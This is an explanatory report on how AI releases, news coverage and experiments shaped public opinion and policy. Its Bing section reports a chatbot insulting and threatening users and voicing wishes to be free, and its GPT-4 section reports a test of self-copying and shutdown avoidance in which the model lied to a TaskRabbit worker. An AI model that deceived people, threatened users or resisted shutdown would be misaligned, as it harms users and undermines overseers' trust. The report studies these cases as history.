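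GPT-3, released in May 2020, was the only release followed by a significant fall in the tone of coverage. Few people outside the field noticed it at the time, so something else in the news that summer may well have caused the fall. Over the whole seven years, tone fell by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, too little for readers to notice, while language about the future became slightly more hopeful. The articles Paluch studied end in December 2024, before the launches of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.

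### Do journalists repeat company hype?

Some critics say AI news is too positive, and others say it is too negative. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, the director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, described the coverage as "industry-led and generally positive, even uncritical". He cited the institute's study of British news from 2018, which found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

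More recent counts of how often AI coverage quotes people from business vary a good deal. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined a sample of *New York Times* articles from the first three months of 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, counted 1,247 appearances by people quoted on ChatGPT and similar systems in ten German newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024. People from business and people from science each accounted for 30% of those appearances.

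The German balance is less reassuring than it looks, because few of the people who spoke as experts offered scientific knowledge of how the technology works and where it fails. Readers would need this knowledge to check a developer's claims. Lüders and colleagues also sorted the experts by type of expertise, and only 20% offered it. About 41% knew how to build AI systems, and most of these worked for AI or software companies. Another 25% spoke about ethics and social consequences. These shares are approximate because a second coder often classified the experts differently.

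Reporters can quote a company without believing it. Barakat's sample included a story about X, formerly Twitter, losing a lawsuit against a group that had studied hate speech on its platform, and a reporter has to quote companies to cover that kind of story. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, offers better evidence for the complaint. It found that coverage was mostly cautious, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. This difference may partly reflect the kind of story, since a short notice about a new product is likely to be positive and to quote nobody else.

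After a public release, journalists can try the model themselves or talk to people who have. In the first months, the German papers most often quoted users of the technology and people affected by it. Experts with knowledge of building AI overtook these groups only in April 2023. When a developer announces a model but withholds it from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, reporters depend far more on the company and the few outsiders it has given access.

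### Do journalists spread exaggerated fear?

Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) make the opposite complaint. They analysed nearly 70,000 headlines about AI and argue that alarmist language in the news contributes to public fear out of proportion to what AI can do. Analysing headlines can reveal such language, but it can't measure the effect on readers.

News coverage of AI focuses on different risks from the ones a user would meet first. For *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (2026), García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues searched six Spanish news outlets for the word "risk" in articles about AI from the year after ChatGPT's launch. Of 547 statements that named who or what was in danger, 28% concerned civilisation or humanity and 27% concerned individuals, for instance through lost jobs or privacy. Only 8% concerned technical systems, the category that includes chatbots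 making things up. The civilisation category is broad and includes espionage and disinformation campaigns as well as extinction. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park found that social and economic effects were the most common subject of generative AI coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

In Spain, news coverage of AI risk rose and fell mainly with what prominent people were saying. Articles mentioned a specific risk 34 times per 100 articles in April 2023, just after the open letter calling for a pause, and 13 times per 100 in August. The total number of mentions was highest in November, when governments met in Britain for a summit on AI safety. GPT-4's release in March may also have contributed to the high rate in April. But the technology did not become safer between April and August, and a reader who judged the danger by how often articles mentioned risks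 would have thought it had more than halved.

North American news outlets cover AI more negatively than outlets in other regions do, but they are even more negative about other subjects. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to judge the tone and implied moral of news articles published in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimate that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other three regions. Among articles from the same North American outlets that were mainly about something else, 41% were negative. North American stories about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than stories from the other regions, but this gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers accounted for the North American stories' more negative tone.

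Some critics combine the two complaints and regard the fear as company hype. García-Orosa and colleagues found several versions of this suspicion in the Spanish press. In one, companies such as OpenAI would rather have politicians debate a distant apocalypse than pass laws that might slow their growth now. Business figures did speak about risk most often in May 2023, when a public statement compared the danger of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But reporters would have asked the companies for comment that month whatever the companies' motives, and some executives played down the danger. Nick Clegg of Meta compared the fears to old panics about radio and the bicycle. An executive's warning may also be correct even if the executive gains from it.

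### Tone and accuracy

The complaint that coverage hypes AI has decent support from evidence on whom journalists quote, especially in the *New York Times*, and the complaint that it stokes fear has some support from how headlines changed after ChatGPT. There is little evidence that either complaint describes what readers came to believe, and the Amsterdam study, which comes closest to testing this, is modest evidence against both.

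These measures of tone also don't show whether coverage became less accurate. "The model gets 95% of answers right" and "the model gets one answer in 20 wrong" are the same claim, but a program that scores sentiment would probably rate them differently. If coverage before ChatGPT was too positive, more negative headlines may have made it more accurate. Positive coverage can mislead just as badly as negative coverage. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an analysis which found that Chinese state-aligned media constantly emphasized national pride and optimism and almost never mentioned risks.

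To measure accuracy, researchers would have to test a model on what an article claims it can do. They would also have to look at what readers infer, because an article can be correct in every sentence and still mislead. For example, a reporter might correctly repeat a developer's announcement that its new model scored higher than most lawyers on a law exam, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model could handle her divorce.

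## Bing's chatbot and GPT-4, spring 2023: misbehaviour in public and the policy response

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. People had to join a waiting list, so the release was at first only partly public, but Microsoft admitted applicants from more than 169 countries and had about a million testers by early March. Some of them were reporters, who could publish what the chatbot wrote to them rather than rely on the company's description of it.

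### What testers saw

The best-known conversation lasted two hours. Kevin Roose described it in the *New York Times* in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). He asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. At first it answered that it didn't know whether it had one. When he urged it to be as unfiltered as possible, it wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Later it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, and a safety filter deleted the message. After about an hour, it said that its real name was Sydney and that it loved him. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it helped him and then went back to declaring its love.

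Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press asked Bing's chatbot about its past mistakes. He reported in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that the chatbot denied them, compared him to Hitler, insulted his face and teeth, and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s.

Microsoft had warned that the chatbot would get some facts wrong, but its hostility was unexpected. After the first week, Microsoft wrote in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that chats of 15 or more questions could provoke replies outside its "designed tone". It explained that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that most users wouldn't run into the problem, though O'Brien had done so after only a handful of questions.

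Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that these were "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers (GBH, 2023). This is misleading because he counted only the cases that became public. If only five in a million testers had encountered such behaviour, and 1,000 of the testers were journalists, the chance of even one journalist encountering it would have been about 0.5%, yet at least two did. Either the behaviour was much more common than Mehdi implied, or it was common among people who talked to the chatbot as reporters do. The second seems more likely, since both journalists had pressed the chatbot about itself.

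On 17 February, the day after the *Times* published Roose's column, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its answer. The chatbot also began to end conversations when users asked about its feelings. Digital Trends (2023) reported that Microsoft had raised the caps to ten turns per session and 120 per day by 8 March.

### What Microsoft already knew

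Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is OpenAI's basic argument for iterative deployment, and the episode supports part of it. Microsoft had used GPT-4, the model behind the chatbot, since late summer 2022. Its own testers and OpenAI's had tried to make the model produce harmful replies, and other teams had attacked the finished product before launch. Yet Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a report on its safety work, lists "conversational drift" in very long chats as something the company learned about during the preview.

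But someone outside the lab had already discovered it. Microsoft had been testing earlier versions of the chatbot in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user there posted on the company's support forum that Sydney had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Another user wrote that the bot should be fixed completely or removed. The customer service representative who replied didn't seem to know what the users were talking about.

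It is unclear how far up the company these complaints went. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, first wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without negative feedback of this type. He later admitted that his team had missed some cases, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). But Bloomberg (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies dating back to November. If that is right, some people at Microsoft knew of the problem, and the company launched the chatbot without telling the public.

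On either account, a small trial was enough to reveal the failure. A paid tester can type 15 questions in an afternoon, so finding out what happens after them doesn't take a million people. Microsoft's own report describes a program that simulates a user and holds whole conversations with Bing to see whether it produces harmful content. The February launch added public attention. A complaint on a support forum had reached one confused employee, but after Roose's column appeared on the front page of the *Times*, Microsoft had to explain itself and change the product within days.

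Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, thought Microsoft had released Bing's chatbot irresponsibly. He accepted that a developer that tries to anticipate every interaction will lose to its competitors, and that it's unclear where to draw the line. But ChatGPT rarely insulted anyone, so he found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had given up OpenAI's safeguards.

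### What Bing implied about later models

The conversation left Roose more worried about AI. He had thought that the biggest problem with chatbots was factual errors, but now he feared that they would learn to persuade people to do harmful things, and might eventually carry out dangerous acts themselves. This prediction has proved fairly accurate, given the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, but the transcript was weak evidence for it. Bing could only write text, and it wrote about its dark wishes after Roose had asked it to imagine some. He knew this, and wrote that the model was guessing at suitable answers and might have drawn on science fiction.

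It was sound to draw the more modest inference that a chatbot that behaves well in a short exchange won't necessarily do so in a long and personal one. Later research has found the same weakness in other models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three models released in 2024 and 2025. They had each model play 275 characters, recorded its internal activity, and looked for the main way that activity varied between characters. In all three models, it varied mainly along a scale that ran from roles like consultant and reviewer to roles like ghost and bard. The ordinary helpful assistant was close to the consultant end.

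The researchers then measured where models fell on this scale during simulated conversations. Coding and practical questions kept them near the assistant's end. Emotional confessions moved them away from it, as did demands that the model reflect on its own nature, which made up most of Roose's questions. One model, talking with a simulated user in distress, drifted away from the assistant's end until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers artificially pushed models far from that end, the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style, similar to the chatbot's in Roose's transcript.

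Practical work doesn't prevent drift altogether. *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of 23 models from ten organisations, found that many lost their usual manner during very long coding sessions, some almost at once and others after tens of steps. A single reminder of the intended character largely restored that manner. Neither study examined Bing, whose hostility may have had other causes, such as how Microsoft adapted the model.

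Bing's hostility was a poor guide to how the next model would behave. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Microsoft revealed that Bing had been running on an early version of it for five weeks, GeekWire reported that day. The Associated Press had described the technology as GPT-3.5, an older model. Bing's testers had therefore been among the first members of the public to use GPT-4, without knowing it. With different training and instructions on top, the same underlying model behaved far better in ChatGPT than someone might have predicted from Bing's threats and declarations of love.

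The release also gave observers good evidence that a developer's assurances before a launch can be wrong. Microsoft was one of the richest companies in the world, had published principles for responsible AI and had tested this model for months, yet it released a chatbot that threatened its users. This evidence also applies to later models, regardless of how they behave.

### GPT-4 and its system card

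GPT-4 was much more capable than the model behind the original ChatGPT, but few people experienced the difference at first. OpenAI offered GPT-4 in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers, and people with free accounts kept using older models until 2024.

The release also came with a system card, a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how more than 50 outside experts tried to misuse the model, and it covers dangers that an ordinary user would never come across. For example, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to find out whether such a system, given a little money and a rented server, could earn more, copy itself and avoid being shut down on its own.

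It couldn't, but in one exercise the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which the researchers had told to reason out loud, wrote that it shouldn't reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

The Alignment Research Center tested early versions of GPT-4, without the further training that might have made them better at these tasks. The version OpenAI released was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI released it before the center had tested it, while acknowledging that nobody could reliably judge these abilities without such a test.

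The most alarming facts about GPT-4 came from an organisation with early access and from a published report. OpenAI could have published the report without releasing the model, but far fewer people would have read it.

### From the pause letter to legislation

Governments did more about AI in the nine months after GPT-4's release than in any earlier period of similar length. The table also gives the dates of two polls on the danger of AI.

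| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Open letter calls for a six-month pause |
| 14 or 21 April | Rethink Priorities polls Americans |
| 16 May | OpenAI's Sam Altman testifies to a US Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May | AI scientists and executives sign a one-sentence statement on extinction |
| Early June | YouGov publishes its British poll |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
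| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit |
| 9 December | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, with rules for general-purpose models |

The documents suggest that the link between the releases and the policy response was less direct than a chain in which each release alarmed the public and the public alarmed its governments.

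The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if they refused. It quotes OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and adds, "That point is now." The letter came out eight days after GPT-4 and uses that model as its threshold, so the release clearly affected its timing. But 11 of the 12 works it cites for the dangers of AI appeared before ChatGPT. It doesn't mention Bing, and its evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans was OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper by Microsoft researchers who had used the model before its release.

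A limited release and two papers would have provided everything the letter cites, but the letter probably wouldn't have reached the same audience. When it made the news on 29 March, it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023). Many of the people who read about it had used ChatGPT or knew somebody who had. No leading developer made the pause it called for.

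Public products played a more obvious part in the Senate hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened it with a fake recording of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Senators said they had been too slow to regulate social media and didn't want to repeat the mistake. Few of them would have wanted to question Altman a year earlier, before ChatGPT was released. He asked for a new agency to license the most powerful models.

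The extinction statement names no model, cites nothing, and says only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who knew about their own models long before the public did. For other signatories, expert warning is hard to separate from public experience. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, has said that ChatGPT convinced him that human-level AI could be much nearer than he had thought. He worked at a university and encountered the chatbot through its public release, like everyone else. But he could interpret it in the light of decades of research, so his change of mind is weak evidence of what other users learned.

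The British government responded mainly to the experts and executives. In March it had published a plan for light regulation that gave little space to extinction. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of the three companies on 24 May. After the extinction statement, he said that people would be concerned by the reports and that the government was "looking very carefully at this". About a week later, he announced the summit. The technology available to the public had hardly changed since March.

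US officials had much of the material for their policy response before spring 2023. The White House had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022, and in January 2023 a federal agency had finished a framework for managing AI risks, ordered by Congress before ChatGPT existed. The voluntary commitments and the executive order added a focus on frontier models. The companies promised outside testing for models more powerful than those already released, a group in which they named GPT-4. The order required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold meant for models not yet released. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that the president had been alarmed by fake images of himself and by voice cloning, and that the latest *Mission: Impossible* film had added to his worries. At least some of the public experience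 behind the order therefore came from a film and from AI products other than chatbots.

The EU had been working on its law the longest. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's launch, member governments agreed on a draft that already mentioned general-purpose AI but left most of the details for later. In 2023 the European Parliament added specific duties for developers of general-purpose models, and in April a group of its negotiators wrote that they shared the core message of the pause letter. The final Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The EU would likely have had some rules for general-purpose models without the public releases, but the releases probably made those rules stricter and more detailed.

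### What the polls measured

If public alarm had driven governments, polls should show a lot of it. Since 2016, YouGov (2023) had been asking Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. No other cause's share rose in the 15 months after February 2022. Support for government contingency plans against AI threats also rose, from 44% to 64%, although it had already risen by 17 points between 2016 and 2022.

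YouGov published these results after the extinction statement but didn't say when it did the interviews, so it's unclear whether respondents had heard of the statement. There was no round between February 2022 and this one, so the increase could come from ChatGPT, Bing, GPT-4, the letter or the coverage of all of them.

The same people were no more likely than a year earlier to expect human extinction in their lifetimes; the share stayed between 9% and 11%. It would probably have risen if they had come to see AI as a large extra danger, unless they had become less worried about something else. The question could have missed a small change, since someone who moves from a 2% chance to a 4% chance will still call extinction unlikely. But the results are consistent with people having started to think of AI when pollsters mentioned extinction, without changing their minds much about how likely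 extinction was. Only 17% said their first thoughts about AI concerned an apocalypse, while 52% thought first of everyday effects such as jobs.

Americans seem to have been no more alarmed. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), from the think tank Rethink Priorities, reports a poll of 2,444 adults taken three or four weeks after the pause letter and before the Senate hearing. Only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war. About 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. Most respondents (72%) worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects in their daily lives.

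Yet 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed one, and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question about regulation in January, after ChatGPT but before Bing and GPT-4, and found 55% in favour. The events of that spring seem to explain the 15-point difference, and local officials had also become more willing to regulate AI over the previous year. But the two polls used different samples and answer options, and another pollster had found 82% support for government regulation in November 2022.

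The two polls differed far more on whether AI would do more good than harm. In January 9% of Americans expected more good, and in April 48% did. The release of Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 is unlikely to have caused a fivefold increase. Elsey and Moss point out that Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have led people to imagine something hostile. If wording can move one answer by 39 points, it could easily account for a 15-point change in another.

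These polls show that the public would accept regulation but wasn't demanding it. Governments were therefore free to act, but the pressure to address extinction risk specifically came mostly from scientists and company executives.

### What has lasted

Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The companies' promises to the White House were never binding. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched at the summit, is now called the AI Security Institute. It still tests frontier models but can't stop a developer from releasing one.

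The EU's rules have been the most durable, and they had the longest history before ChatGPT. Undoing them requires a new law, whereas a president can cancel an executive order with a signature. The duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, restricting a model's sale in the EU, or fining its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

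## Experiments: what using a model, and what hearing an argument, do to beliefs

Danes who used ChatGPT were more likely than other Danes to come to accept AI in healthcare, but the survey couldn't show that using ChatGPT changed their minds, because people choose whether to use a chatbot. An experiment can test this by deciding at random who uses the chatbot. The two groups should differ only by chance at the start, so a clear difference afterwards is probably an effect of using it.

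### The British experiment

For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Matthias Haslberger, Jane Gingrich and Jasmine Bhatia had 1,041 working-age British adults do three office tasks in July 2023. Participants improved a rude email full of mistakes, judged how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were, and answered questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered the same questions about AI and government policy.

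People who used ChatGPT for this work did not become more afraid for their jobs or more hostile to AI, although the researchers had predicted both.

| Opinion | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or other software will probably take my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 (2.4) |
| I will probably lose my job within five years through lack of technological skill | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 (1.8) |
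| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 (2.9) |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 (3.1) |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 (3.0) |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 (3.1) |

The null results for job loss make a large increase in fear very unlikely. However, the average for the second question may hide opposite changes among people with and without a degree. Among people without a degree, 6% of those who didn't use ChatGPT feared losing out to someone with better skills, compared with 14% of those who did. Among graduates, the shares were 11% and 8%. The researchers compared many subgroups, so a few differences of this kind could be due to chance.

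People who used ChatGPT also wanted more from the government. Their support for state-funded training was 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale, and they placed themselves a third of a point further left on an eleven-point scale. There was weaker evidence that they were keener on guaranteed jobs and unemployment benefits. Haslberger and colleagues infer that they felt safe themselves but were concerned for others. The written answers don't fit this very well. When the researchers asked what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on work, people who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly less about job losses and slightly more about AI's limitations. (The question asked for an answer in their own words, but 37 of them seem to have had ChatGPT write it.)

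This is much better evidence than the Danish survey provides that using a chatbot makes people more favourable to AI. It also suggests that chatbot use didn't cause the growing wariness that pollsters found after ChatGPT's launch. News coverage and conversation are likelier causes.

The ten-point fall in the last row of the table probably doesn't reflect learning. A chatbot's skill with emails is little evidence about whether AI threatens humanity, and someone who found it more capable than she expected should, if anything, conclude that very powerful AI is nearer. Most participants probably didn't use the best model available at the time. YouGov recruited them from a pool in which 84% had free accounts, which ran on an older model than GPT-4.

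The researchers asked their questions immediately after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the effects lasted. All participants already had a ChatGPT account, though 23% said they never used it. Complete newcomers might have reacted more strongly. Haslberger and his co-authors warn that their findings reflect conditions in mid-2023. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), they think people may become more worried about their own jobs as AI improves and companies use it more.

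### METR's trial with software developers

The British researchers could not check whether anyone's opinion was correct. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4, asked software developers how much time AI saved them and was able to check their answers.

In the trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for programming in early 2025.

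Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The measured times came from the developers' own records, so they had evidence that their impression was wrong. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they were not bad at estimating time in general. But they did each task only once, with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and checking the results.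 Some said this took less effort, which could easily have made the work seem faster than it was.

People who learn from experience tend to underweight rare events, but these developers misjudged something that affected their work every day. Their forecast was off by 43 points, and using the tools corrected it by only four. They also had better feedback than most AI users, since code often fails visibly and other developers review it. Someone who plans a holiday with a chatbot gets far less feedback.

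The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they evidently noticed many of its failures, but they misjudged its overall effect on their work. The projects were large, old and strict about quality, and the developers knew them extremely well, which left AI less room to help than it would have had on a new project. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the slowdown to other kinds of programming.

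The slowdown has since ended. METR (2026) reported in February that ten of the original developers, using tools from late 2025, took 18% less time with AI than without it, while 47 newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the figures probably understate the time saved, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

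METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two models and asked them to make a program for training AI run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours.

Programmers who feel that AI speeds them up are therefore much more likely to be right than they were in early 2025, but it's less clear that they know by how much. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Seven people answered at least two of the questions about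 value with ten times or more. METR could look at the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that they remembered the 2025 trial and adjusted their estimates, though their work may also differ from that of the other groups. A participant in that trial made the same adjustment in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, accepting the result as a reason to be less confident about feeling faster. If METR's explanation is right, these people judged better because someone had measured the effect, and more hours with the tools would not have done the same.

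METR's trial gives OpenAI's argument some indirect support, because METR used products anyone could buy and didn't need a developer's permission. But the trial needed only 16 programmers, and a limited release could have given them access.

### The Harvard event

People can also change their minds about AI without using it. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments raised by the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to make safe because they learn from human writing.

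In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies developed it mostly unimpeded. People answered before and after the event by choosing one of seven probability ranges. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times and could be matched.

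The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 people raised theirs and six lowered theirs. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates how persuasive the event was. Those two figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people crossing the boundary could move the median by 20 points.

How far people moved depended on how much they said they had already heard about the subject.

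| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence that expertise makes people more sceptical. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people impressed by the talk may have decided that they had known little beforehand. That alone would produce some of the pattern in the table.

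The people who came to a talk with such an alarming title were not typical. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and people the talk didn't persuade may have been less willing to answer the second. Those who answered both had just spent an hour with the speaker and might have felt some pressure to agree with him, though they answered anonymously.

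There was also no control group. Asking the audience at another science talk the same questions twice would have shown how much people's answers change when they simply have an hour to think. A second audience, listening to someone who thinks the risk is tiny, would have been an even more useful comparison. If newcomers in that audience had lowered their estimates by 12 points, the rise at Harvard would mainly be evidence that newcomers move toward the view they heard last.

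Even if the talk caused the whole change, it may not have made anyone better calibrated. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their median answer was 5% and their mean 16%. The Harvard newcomers started far above those figures and moved further away, so they became less accurate if the researchers are right, but more accurate if MIRI's leaders, who put the chance above 90%, are right. The researchers' survey was more than two years old, and its question didn't ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded, but an updated survey wouldn't settle which group is right.

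Before the event, people who knew little about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew a lot. Afterwards, the newcomers' estimates were higher than those of the well-informed. This gives some reason to doubt that the newcomers were simply catching up. If they had been learning arguments that the others had already taken into account, we would expect their estimates to end up close to the others'. The well-informed may have become too attached to their old estimates, but the newcomers may equally have overreacted to a vivid case they had just heard for the first time.

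Confidence also rose, with the largest increase among newcomers, at 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher confidence and changed estimates as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but a misleading talk could have had the same effect. If the new estimates are wrong, being more confident in them makes people worse calibrated.

### Written warnings

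Reading about AI's dangers can also change opinions in one sitting, though not on every subject. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned Americans before and after they read articles. Of the 815 people in the analysis, 97 read warnings about catastrophic risks, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterward, those 97 viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith that testing could make AI safe.

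The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the articles had changed people's views of AI's effect on society than if they hadn't. For views on safety testing, the figure was 37. For whether AI would replace human workers, the data were about seven times more likely if the articles had made no difference, so they probably had little effect on that belief. The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, although that topic was much closer to what the articles were about.

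The finding on safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked everyone one set of questions about testing before the reading and a different set after it, so the later questions may have drawn more pessimistic answers whatever people had read. They could have checked this by comparing people who read the warnings with people who read neutral articles, but they analysed the readers of the warnings separately.

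The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described the software in human terms, as something that thinks and makes decisions, and others did not. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions. This is some evidence against the common worry among critics of AI journalism that headlines mislead readers by making AI sound alive. Months of such headlines might still affect readers, even if a single reading doesn't.

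*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested how well different messages about AI rouse a general audience. Among 1,063 people, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children did best. The researchers recommend building public demand for regulation around these everyday concerns. That may be good campaigning, but a message's power to mobilise people has no obvious connection with how probable or serious the harm is. A public that hears only the most effective messages could become more concerned while getting a less accurate idea of which risks are largest.

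Using ChatGPT made British adults less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, and hearing Soares made Harvard newcomers think a catastrophe more probable. The sizes of these changes can't be compared, because one is measured as a share of people and the other as an average probability. Users can check what a chatbot writes today, but this gives them little information about a much stronger system. Newcomers who hear an argument about such a system have almost no way to check it.

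### Demonstrations

A demonstration might fill part of this gap. Someone who uses AI only to draft letters can learn that an AI agent is able to break into a computer network by watching one do it on a test network. The fake recording of Senator Blumenthal's voice at the 2023 Senate hearing was a demonstration of this kind.

However, the presenter of a demonstration chooses what to show. If a model succeeds at a task once in 20 attempts, the presenter can film that success, and viewers can't tell from the video that the other 19 attempts failed. Users at least find out how often the model fails at the tasks they give it.

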